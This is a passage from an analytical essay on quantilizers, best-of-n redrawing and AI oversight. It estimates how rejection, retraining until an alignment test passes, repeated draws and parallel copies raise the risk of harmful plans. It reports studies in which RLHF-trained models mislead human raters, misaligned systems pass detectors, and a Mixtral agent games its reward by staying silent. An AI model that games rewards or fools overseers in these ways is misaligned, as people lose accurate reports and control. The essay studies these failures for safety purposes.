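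If the harmful plans fill the top ten-thousandth, this comes to about 0.1%, ten times the risk of a single draw, even though half of these users stop at their second plan. The multiplier has no upper limit, because ln(1/δ) keeps growing as δ shrinks, but it grows slowly. A plan in the top millionth becomes only about 15 times as likely. The average number of draws also has no limit, since a user whose first plan was very good may wait an extremely long time for a better one.

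If the user keeps redrawing this way, each new favourite becomes the standard for the next. This is best-of-n again, since the latest favourite is always the best draw so far. The probability that the k-th favourite lies in the top fraction δ of plans equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean ln(1/δ) is less than k. If the harmful plans are again the top ten-thousandth, the third favourite is harmful 0.5% of the time, the fifth 4.8% and the tenth 56%. Few people would have the patience to reach a tenth favourite, because 10,000 draws produce only about ten favourites on average.

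Users can also lower their standards as they redraw. If a user who tends to favor harmful plans gets tired and accepts whatever comes next, the risk falls, because their acceptance rates for harmful and harmless plans move closer together. The same tiredness in a discerning overseer raises the risk. A user who finds nothing acceptable may also give up and return to the best of the rejected plans, which is equivalent to best-of-n sampling.

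### Regenerate buttons and parallel attempts

A "regenerate" button suits a fixed standard if the user discards the earlier answers. If the user can still return to them, the button suits comparing the answers just as well.

Some products run several attempts at once so that users can compare them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can produce several responses to one task so that the user can "pick the best approach", according to a company announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) describes the command-line version, in which the user sets the number of attempts, from one to four, and chooses among the results. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a guide on the same site, suggests reading all three versions of a difficult rewrite and picking the cleanest, or writing a script that chooses by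 objective criteria.

With four attempts the multiplier is at most 4, so even if harmful plans always looked best, the risk in the running example would be 0.04%. A user who dislikes all four can ask for four more, but if their standard stays the same, using batches adds little to the risk of reading plans one at a time. If they find one plan in twenty acceptable, about 19% of batches will contain an acceptable plan. Picking the best of each four and then accepting 19% of those picks gives a multiplier of at most 22, compared with 20 for reading one at a time.

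Some users ask another model to do the comparison. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes asking Codex for four versions, then giving all four to GPT-5 with the original request and asking which fits best. This is still best-of-4. Coder, a maker of developer tools, documents a mode that waits for several runs and then "synthesizes the strongest result". If that means merging parts of different runs, the result may be one that no single run produced. The limit of n then no longer applies, because it assumes that the selector returns one of the draws unchanged.

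A similar caution applies when users explain what they disliked before redrawing. Their complaint changes the distribution of possible answers, making the next one more likely to please them.

### Does approval track quality?

The odds rule makes this a question about two numbers, how often people accept bad outputs and how often they accept good ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come close to measuring the two acceptance rates in the odds rule. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false. On the last question, it always argued against the participant's answer. Participants switched 76%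 of the time when the advisor's answer was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that chance could easily explain. The ratio in the odds rule is therefore about 1.1, which means that participants' approval did almost nothing to filter out false answers.

This was a hard case, since the researchers had picked the last question from those the participant was least sure about. On the first question, where participants were confident and the model had no track record yet, they accepted 81% of the true answers and 61% of the false ones. The ratio of false to true acceptance rates was 0.75, which offers only limited protection, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

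Feedback helped participants far more than intuition did. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they followed the wrong assistant more often than the right one. These figures measure trust in an assistant rather than in single answers, so they are only rough stand-ins for acceptance rates. If one in ten of a source's answers is wrong, about 3% of accepted answers would be wrong at the rates with feedback, and about 12% at the rates without it.

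Most people who redraw can't easily tell whether an answer is right. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or career advice arrive late or never. In the conversations they studied, flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success, and it has no connection with whether an answer is right.

People who get AI advice also become less willing to withhold an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer. With no money at stake, those who received wrong AI advice answered more questions and felt more confident than a group without AI, but they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the other group. Paying participants for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that people can apply a stricter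 standard when they have a reason to.

Ratings from ordinary use point in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where the markers of harm often included regret, such as users wishing they hadn't sent a message Claude drafted, so users penalised the harm they noticed. These ratings can't be converted into acceptance rates, because they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

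The same researchers also tested an automatic selector. They took 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt the model into taking over a user's judgment, and selected among them with a standard reward model. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering responses much. These responses were spread fairly evenly across the reward model's ranking, and best-of-n does not change the risk when they are spread evenly. The finding is tentative because the prompts were synthetic and the grader was noisy.

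Worse, training on approval may raise the acceptance rate of bad outputs in particular. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses got a perfect rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common on a benchmark about selling products.

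The best-known study of this effect is weaker than it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, people's approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering setup, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for computer programs. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training setup. The questions were about long stories, and the software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and instead learned to give answers that sounded right.

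When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model in one of the three setups, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming of the reward model disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for approval can create incentives to mislead. Still, the increases that Wen and colleagues report are poor evidence about normal training. The error rates from before RLHF are less open to this objection, and they were already high. People working under time pressure approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers.

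None of these studies measured how people react to plans as rare and as damaging as those in the running example, and the ratio for such plans could be much larger than for wrong answers to physics questions. But if people accept 38% of the harmless plans, the ratio can't exceed about 2.6, even if they accept every harmful one. Easily satisfied users are poor judges, but they accept too many harmless plans for the ratio to be large. It can become dangerously large only when people reject nearly all the harmless plans.

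### A long run of refusals is a warning

The number of draws doesn't matter for one request with known acceptance rates. Across many requests, though, the ones that take the most draws tend to be the riskiest, because people reject nearly every answer when they ask for something that an honest answer can't give them.

Suppose that nine requests in ten are ordinary, and that the user accepts half of the plans for these, whether harmful or not. The tenth request is for a plan that multiplies the user's money by fifty. For this request, the user accepts one in a thousand harmless plans and half of the harmful ones. An accepted plan is then harmful 0.01% of the time for ordinary requests and 4.8% of the time for the money request. Practically everyone who is still drawing after rejecting twenty plans has made the money request, so twenty rejections are a sign of the extra risk even though they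 didn't cause it.

The same thing happens when models write code and tests check it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that resample until their code passes a set of unit tests. Resampling can't lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much compute is used. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The odds rule may explain this. Easy problems produce a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that wrongly accepted solutions are more common on harder mathematics benchmarks, and that drawing more samples doesn't eliminate them.

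After twenty refusals, a sensible user would examine the next plan more carefully or ask whether the request was reasonable.

### Retraining until a test passes

The most expensive form of redrawing is to train an AI system, test whether it is aligned (whether it really has the aims its developers intended), discard it if it fails, and train another. Matt MacDermott gives an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). A developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system when picked at random. The test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones.

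If the developer retrains with a fresh random idea until a system passes, the chance that the system is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. Each system has an 18% chance of passing, so this takes between five and six training runs on average. If the developer instead penalises the system during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to stay near 10%, because in his example a small change is enough for any misaligned system to pass.

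He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation. Alice is redrawing with a fixed standard, while Bob's candidates can prepare for his test. An agent that revises its plan to meet an overseer's objections resembles Bob's candidates.

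MacDermott admits that real developers are somewhere between the two. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score rather than a pass, so their standard rises as scores improve. A developer who trains ten systems and keeps the one with the best alignment score is doing best-of-10. The benefit of retraining also shrinks quickly if fewer systems are aligned or the test is worse at telling them apart. If 1% of systems are aligned and they pass the test only twice as often as the others, retraining until one passes gives the developer about a 2% chance of an aligned system.

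Part of his argument depends on the training runs being independent draws. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, calls this very unrealistic. The ideas come from the same people in the same research community, and if alignment is hard, it is hard for all of them. So each failure should lower the developer's estimate of how many ideas work.

Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a system that passes on the first run is still aligned with probability 50%. But a developer who always retrains until something passes will get a pass in either case. The passing system is aligned 69% of the time if some ideas work and never if none do, so the policy succeeds 35% of the time rather than 50%. A system that passes after ten failures is aligned only 19% of the time.

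A comment under MacDermott's post observes that several tests would help if they were independent. In his example, a system is aligned with probability 90% if it passes two such tests and 99% if it passes three. A second test adds nothing if exactly the same systems fool both. Independence seems hard to get, at least for tests that use language models as judges. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight such judges.

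Asking more judges and taking a majority vote can backfire. Iyengar proves that, with many draws, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. For example, suppose that strict judges share a weakness, and each accepts any harmful plan with probability 60% but any harmless one with probability 30%. A majority of three accepts 65% of harmful plans and 22% of harmless ones, so a harmful plan goes from twice as likely to be accepted as a harmless one to three times as likely. If all three judges have to agree, it is eight times as likely.

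The reply also disputes that developers should always keep their tests out of training. A passing system's chance of being aligned depends on the share of systems that are aligned to begin with as well as on the test. If training on the test made it useless but raised that share from 10% to 60%, a passing system would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from retraining. The reply offers no experiments to show whether training on a test ever has such an effect. If misaligned systems pass a test more often than aligned ones, retraining is harmful, and the developer would do better to keep the first system. The reply's example is a test that rewards a system for confessing few mistakes, which favours systems that never confess.

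Its main practical advice is to use good tests on runs the developer intends to throw away, to learn which ideas are bad. A developer who simply redraws ignores this information. In the example with two possibilities, a developer who has seen ten failures has good reason to suspect the whole list, and should look for better ideas instead of deploying the eleventh system just because it passed.

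## What happens when every draw is acted on?

In the cases so far, the user draws many plans but carries out only one. Suppose a company asks the 0.01-quantilizer for a plan every morning and carries out whatever it gets. Because nobody compares or rejects the plans, each day's risk stays at one in ten thousand, but the company takes that risk again every day.

### Harms that add up

Let k be the number of plans the company carries out. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is at most

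1 − (1 − ε/q)^k,

which is never more than kε/q. Best-of-n has the same formula when the harmful options rank highest, but a better ranking can lower the risk there. Ranking can't help a company that acts on every draw, because it carries out each harmful plan that turns up.

On the other hand, the company benefits from every plan. In the running example, both procedures carry a 63% risk at 10,000 draws, but the company gets 10,000 fairly good plans while the best-of-n user gets one very good plan.

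The table compares the company with a second one that draws its daily plans straight from γ.

| Plans carried out (k) | Chance of any harm, 0.01-quantilizer | Chance of any harm, γ | Expected harmful plans, 0.01-quantilizer | Expected harmful plans, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
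| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10 | 0.1 |

At one plan a day, the first company waits about 27 years on average for its first harmful plan, and the second about 2,700 years. The total risk grows for both. The expected number of harmful plans is always 100 times higher for the quantilizer, however long the two companies go on. (The chances of any harm get closer together at the bottom of the table, but only because neither can exceed 100%.)

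This constant ratio holds whenever harm is additive, meaning the total harm is the sum of the harms of the separate draws. The expected harm of each draw is at most 1/q times that of a draw from γ, so the expected harm of k draws is at most 1/q times that of k draws from γ. Taylor derived this for repeated games.

The argument holds even if the draws aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values. Dependence does affect how the harm is distributed. An agent that drew one plan and repeated it for 10,000 days would have only a 0.01% chance of doing any harm, but if it did harm, it would do so 10,000 times.

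If harm is additive, a quantilizer's risk relative to careful people doing the same amount of work is the same after a thousand draws as after one. The absolute risk may still be too high, in which case the designer has to choose q based on the risk of the whole run.

### Harms that depend on the combination

Some harm results only from several draws combined. Suppose a careful trader decides at random each day whether to sell a block of shares, with a 50% chance of selling, and the market would crash if the trader sold on twenty days in a row. For any given twenty days, the chance of that is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

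An agent with q = 1/2 chooses from the better half of the options each day. If selling always has a slightly higher proxy score than holding, the agent sells on all twenty days and the crash is certain. This happens even though no single choice is more than twice as likely as under γ and no single sale does any damage.

This is joint harm, and for independent draws the limit on it is much weaker. The probability of a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each step is at most 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the sequence is at most

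(1/q)^k

times as likely. With q = 0.01, three plans are enough for a multiplier of a million, which could turn a base risk of one in a million into a certainty.

Taylor shows the difference with a game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that many points. It plays twice, and γ picks both numbers uniformly at random. Let q = 1/8.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. Under γ, each number has a 1/8 chance of falling in that range, so there is a 1/64 chance that both do. If all the harm comes from pairs where both numbers are in that range, the agent does 64 times the expected harm of γ.

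If the agent quantilizes the pair instead, it ranks pairs by their total and draws from the best eighth. These pairs add up to at least 1.5 and form a triangle with an area of 1/8. The corner square takes up one eighth of this triangle, so the agent lands there one time in eight, which is eight times as often as γ.

Sampling from the triangle is safer but scores lower than quantilizing each game separately. The total averages about 1.667 over the triangle, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing (0.9375 per game) and 1 for γ itself. The table adds two variants that make the comparison fairer.

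| Rule | Average total score | Largest multiplier for joint harm | Largest multiplier for additive harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw both numbers from γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 0.354 | 1.646 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Quantilize the pair, q = 1/8 | 1.667 | 8 | 4 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 1/8 | 1.875 | 64 | 8 |
| Quantilize the pair, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 | 11.3 |

When the limit on joint harm is the same, the two methods score almost equally. So with only two games, most of the lost points come from the stricter limit, and planning the games together makes little difference. When harm is additive, the pair quantilizer with q = 1/8 loses points for unnecessary protection. It makes no single number more than four times as likely as under γ, though the designer would have allowed a factor of eight.

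A designer who assumes that harm is additive can be badly wrong, as Taylor's second example shows. An AI trades one share of Google every minute, and γ buys or sells with equal probability. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI's trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer will run it.

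Each trade is at most twice as likely as under γ, so on the additive assumption this trader is at most twice as harmful as a coin. But even for a program of only 1,000 bits, the trader makes the whole sequence of trades about 10^301 times as likely as it is under γ.

Taylor adds that independent quantilization would not produce this outcome. A trading agent that ranks each minute's options by expected profit has no reason to favour the bits of a particular program, so the bits it produces depend on the market. The example is a reason not to assume that harm is additive, but it doesn't show that repeated quantilizers tend to write malicious code.

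The crash is the more realistic danger, because in that case the proxy score favours the same option every day, and the harm comes from repeating it too often. The multiplier reaches (1/q)^k only when each option in the harmful combination scores well on its own. Many ordinary harms meet this condition. For example, a farm that pumps a little more groundwater each season benefits every season until its well runs dry.

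Taylor left open whether an assumption between the two could rule out the malicious program but still allow independent quantilizing. Limiting how many draws can interact is a partial answer. If the total harm is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m draws, then each term, and therefore the total, grows by at most a factor of (1/q)^m, whatever k is.

Suppose harm comes only from pairs of plans that clash, as two medicines can, and any two plans from γ clash with probability one in a billion. A hundred plans contain 4,950 pairs, so the risk under γ is about five in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply this by up to 10,000, for a risk of about 5%. That is far too high for many purposes, but it is still a meaningful limit on the risk, which the general bound's factor of 100^100 is too large to provide. To rely on the 5% figure, the designer has to know that larger groups of plans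 don't interact.

### Choosing a whole plan at once

A general remedy is to extend the pair quantilizer to the entire sequence of actions. This whole-plan quantilizer treats each sequence as a single option, ranks the sequences by total score, and draws one from the top fraction q. The 1/q bound then covers every kind of harm, joint or additive. In the market example, a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 1/2 causes a crash at most about twice in a million runs.

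For the same q, an agent that quantilizes whole plans has much less freedom than one that quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.01, the KL divergence for a whole plan is 4.61 nats, which averages about 0.046 nats a step over 100 steps. Quantilizing each step separately allows 4.61 nats at every step.

In Taylor's game extended to 100 numbers, γ averages 50 points, and using a separate 0.01-quantilizer for each number averages 99.5. A single 0.01-quantilizer over the whole plan averages only about 57.7, because much higher totals are too rare among random sequences. Its lead over γ grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the lead per step shrinks as the plan gets longer.

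Planning the steps together matters more in a long game than it did with two numbers. To keep the joint multiplier at 100, the agent would have to use q = 0.955 for each of 100 separate choices. It would avoid only the worst 4.5% of options at each step and average about 52 points. The whole-plan quantilizer improves on γ's average by more than three times as much, because it can accept any mixture of high and low numbers with a good total.

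If harm is additive, the whole-plan rule has the same guarantee as separate quantilizing. A hundred steps with a base risk of one in a million each give the plan a base risk of one in ten thousand, and a factor of 100 can raise that to 1%, as in the earlier table. The actual increase in risk depends on how plans are scored. In the 100-number game, no single number becomes more than about 1.5 times as likely as under γ. But if one fraudulent step is enough to put a plan at the top of the ranking, quantilizing can make that step 100 times as likely.

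An agent that draws 100 complete plans from γ and carries out the best one has a multiplier of at most 100, however many steps each plan has. If the agent instead draws 100 options at every step and takes the best each time, the multiplier is at most 100^100 over 100 steps. Both methods could be described as best-of-100, so a designer needs to know which one the software uses.

It is also hard to decide where a plan ends. If the agent quantilizes a plan for each week, its weekly plans can combine just as its daily ones did, and after a year the limit on joint harm is 100^52. The plan has to include all the actions that might interact, which for a long-lived agent could mean its entire working life.

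Forum critics of quantilizers argue that this leaves too little power for the tasks people most want help with. Curing cancer would take a plan that almost no person would come up with, so an agent that stays close to ordinary human plans won't find one. Choosing every step from the top 1% might produce such a plan, but only by leaving the distribution that made the plans trustworthy. Their objection seems right for very ambitious tasks, but a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.01 is enough for tasks that one careful person in a hundred would do well.

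### Drawing a plan one step at a time

An agent in the real world usually can't write out its whole plan in advance, because it has to react to what happens. One proposal from AI safety forums is to work out the distribution over whole plans and then sample from it step by step, with each step depending on the earlier ones.

In the two-number game, the agent would first draw a number above 0.5, with higher numbers more likely. If it drew 0.6, it would draw the next number from 0.9 to 1, since the total has to reach 1.5. If it drew 0.95, it could draw anything from 0.55 up. The resulting pairs have exactly the same distribution as the pair quantilizer's. When the harms of the steps are linked, the agent limits the combined harm without anyone having to list the dangerous combinations.

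The difficulty is in computing the first step. The agent should choose a first step a with probability

γ(a) × (the chance that a plan starting with a, and continued from γ, ends in the top fraction q) / q.

For every possible first step, the agent has to estimate how well random continuations turn out, and small errors build up. If it overestimates the probability of each step of some plan by 5%, that plan becomes about 130 times too likely after 100 steps. A commenter on the proposal objected that there is rarely an exact way to split a plan into steps. The reply was that the agent could sample plans approximately and then reject finished ones at the right rate, since it knows how likely each should be. This works if the agent samples the whole plan before acting, but it can't reject a plan it has already half carried out.

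### Kosoy's version for changing situations

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, kept an additive penalty but placed it on the situations an agent encounters. She used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows the reward for each state and has a trusted reference policy, which takes the place of γ. Each state also has a hidden penalty of zero or more, and the agent knows only a limit on the average penalty under the reference policy.

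Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time the agent spends in a state and the share the reference policy spends there. (Later time may count for less, through a discount.) Kosoy proves that the agent's guaranteed result is

average reward − η·M,

where η can be the average amount by which the reward overstates true value under the reference policy. The worst case is one in which the entire penalty sits on the state whose share of time has grown most. So M is the multiplier again, for time spent in states rather than for single choices. Her agent, which follows what she calls a quantilal policy, maximizes this guaranteed result.

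Suppose people drive a delivery robot on ordinary streets 90% of the time, on a fast road 9% of the time and through a private yard 1% of the time. The rewards are 0, 5 and 10 per hour, respectively. The robot can divide its time as it likes, as long as it spends no more than M times as long in each place as people do. With M = 10, it can spend 10% of its time in the yard and 90% on the fast road, for an average reward of 5.5 per hour. With M = 100, it can spend all its time in the yard and earn 10 per hour.

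If η is 0.1, the guaranteed result is 4.5 for M = 10 and 0 for moving into the yard, so the robot chooses M = 10. If η is 0.01, the results are 5.4 and 9, so it moves into the yard. Taylor's designer fixes q, while Kosoy's fixes η, which sets the penalty for each increase in the multiplier.

An agent in a Markov decision process can't always reach the states it wants, so in general there is no simple top fraction to draw from. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* reduces the calculation of the agent's policy to a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends on each action in each state, and a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time. When the discount shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the agent can use the same rule throughout, but it usually has to randomize its actions, unlike an ordinary maximizer.

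The additive penalty is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state can include some history. In the market example, the designer could add a counter for the number of sales in a row, which takes 21 states. The agent could then spend at most M times as much time in the "twenty sales in a row" state as the reference policy does. For the malicious program, the state would have to include everything written in the file so far. A million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, and no computer could solve a problem of that size. The method handles joint harm well when the designer knows what kind of combination to worry about.

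### Quantilizing whole episodes in practice

Carey's video-game experiments test whole-plan quantilizing, because each option is a complete policy scored over an entire episode. People playing with a keyboard or similar controls recorded 901 episodes for the car and 3,835 for the one-legged robot. The proxy for the robot was how far it leaned forward, while the true score counted the distance it travelled and how long it stayed up. In pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted from that a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

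The maximizing robot leaned forward and fell over, and the maximizing pinball agent trapped the ball. Carey tried quantilizers with q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation only for the robot, and even there the larger values of q helped little.

Part of the explanation is that the selection works on whole episodes, but the networks learn separate moves. A network can therefore start with one player's tactics and continue with another's, producing an episode that no player recorded. The 1/q bound doesn't cover such an episode.

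The robot departs even further from the theory. At each joint, the network predicted the chances of a push forward, a push back and no push, and the robot used the average of the three, weighted by those chances. So the most successful quantilizer in the study made no random choices, and its averaged moves may be ones that no player made. In pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the selection they were trained on.

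These results are encouraging for copying good episodes, which is sensible anyway. They provide very little evidence about whether the joint bound holds for a learned agent, because testing that would require agents that draw at random from a known distribution over plans. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

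### What a learned imitator can't rule out

In practice, γ would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model must give some probability to things its demonstrators would never do. The paper criticizes the usual way of training language models, which maximizes a reward while limiting the KL divergence from an imitator, but its argument also applies to quantilizers.

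An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrators behave, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. Every such program has a variant that behaves the same way until some new event happens, then pursues the reward as effectively as possible.

If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. The variant therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the goal and a few technical details. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the variant, and its KL divergence from the imitator will never exceed about Δ bits, however long the agent keeps acting.

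A small allowance may not keep a long run safe, because once the agent starts to behave strangely, the imitator treats that behaviour as evidence about the person it is imitating and predicts more of it.

Suppose the imitator gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person will always do X from now on. Its other hypotheses treat X as one harmless option among many and give it a 1% chance at each step. If the agent keeps doing X, the imitator's probabilities for X over the first five steps are 1%, 1%, 2%, 50% and 99%. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 will do X every time if X has the highest score. By the fifth step, even a draw straight from the imitator would almost certainly be X.

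A whole-plan quantilizer does much better. The plan of always doing X has a base probability of about one in a million, so the agent picks it at most once in ten thousand runs. KL limits are weaker here as well, because an allowance of 13.8 nats can make that plan certain, and smaller allowances can still give it a large probability.

So the 1/q bound still holds despite the objection, as long as it covers whole plans, but it applies to the imitator's base risk. That risk can be well above zero even if no demonstrator would ever take the harmful action. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a person never does X, but an imitator of that person does X with some tiny probability. An agent identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

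More data helps surprisingly little. It takes a more complicated event to surprise an imitator that has seen more of the world, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tried a version of this on a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent, which started from the same model, played the teacher. The agent got a reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the software strictly limited the agent's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

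The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tends to get an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. They used most of their allowance early to start the silence. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none of the allowance. The agent with an allowance of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

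Over 256 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.04 nats per token, close to the 0.046 per step for the 0.01-quantilizer above. Behaviour can be abnormal at some steps even when the average is low. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence allowed, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

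An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on has a teacher who stays silent in this way. If they are right, the base model produces such conversations more often than people do. GPT-3.5, another language model, chose the base model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

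The experiment supports the part of the theory in which an agent exploits simple behaviour that the imitator can't rule out. It doesn't test whether an agent would wait for a new event and then pursue its reward at any cost, which the authors say current systems are too weak to do. It also doesn't test quantilizers. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations could make silence at most 100 times as common as in the base model, whereas a limit of 10 nats allows far larger increases.

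### Asking for help, and the replies

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign an ordinary action 80%, 90% and 95%, the imitator gives it 80%. If they assign a strange action 0%, 0.1% and 2%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

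If the true hypothesis is in the set, this imitator is no more likely than the real demonstrator to take any given action. A quantilizer that divides the imitator's probabilities by q, and asks for help when too little probability is left to fill the top slice, would then be at most 1/q times as likely as the demonstrator to take that action. This would restore the guarantee that designers originally wanted.

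The requests for help do become rarer. An earlier theorem shows that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite total. That still permits a slow decline, such as one where the agent asks on about 2.5% of steps after 10,000 steps. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it well. The authors suggest that a group of differently trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

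Replies to a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, are mostly about usefulness. One commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answers that if people can extend their idea of reward to a new situation, they can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour too. The first commenter isn't convinced, and points out that people can reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if the steps it takes look nothing like what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues largely concede this, since they promise only decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

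A third reply suggests checking whether the agent's output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. Once a teacher has gone silent, each further token of silence looks ordinary, but a summary of the conversation would look very odd. Checking at several scales would therefore come closer to judging the whole plan, though nobody in the discussion tested it.

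*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another forum discussion, starts from the observation that recent training methods change a model's behaviour in small steps, which should make bizarre solutions less likely. A commenter replies that limiting KL divergence works mainly from sentence to sentence. It prevents gibberish, but the model can still write long, natural paragraphs that conclude it should cheat. This reply is based on intuition, not measurement, but it fits the Mixtral results.

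Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the original objection, are not very worried about imitation itself. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) examines six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival, and explains why they think each one fails. This is consistent with their earlier paper, because an imitator that gives a dangerous plan a probability of one in a million can be safe enough to use as it is, while an agent that searches for high rewards among everything to which the imitator assigns some probability may find that plan and follow it.

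## How does the risk change when many copies run at once?

A company that carries out one plan a day from the 0.01-quantilizer takes 10,000 days to reach a 63% chance of harm. If it instead runs 10,000 copies of the agent, each drawing one plan, it reaches the same chance in a morning. A company carrying out one plan a day can stop and investigate after the first harmful one, but with many copies running at once, all the plans may be under way before anyone notices a problem. If the company ran a million copies, about a hundred of the plans would be harmful.

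It also matters whether the copies draw separately or all act on the same draw.

### Separate draws and shared draws

Suppose a million copies of a safer agent each carry out one plan, with a risk of one in ten million per draw. A 0.01-quantilizer has this risk if its base risk is one in a billion and the harmful options rank highest.

If the copies draw independently, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

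1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 9.5%.

Now suppose the company draws a single plan and sends it to all the copies. The chance of any failure is one in ten million, but if the plan is harmful, all million copies fail together. The expected number of failures is still 0.1.

So the safer arrangement depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, as when any copy could leak the only master password, having all the copies share one draw is about a million times safer. If scattered failures are tolerable but simultaneous ones are not, separate draws are safer. A health service can cope with one hospital giving wrong doses for a day, but probably not with every hospital doing so.

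The table gives the chance of disaster for a million copies, including an intermediate case where a thousand companies each run a thousand copies on one shared draw.

| Failures needed for a disaster | Every copy draws separately | Groups of 1,000 share a draw | All copies share one draw |
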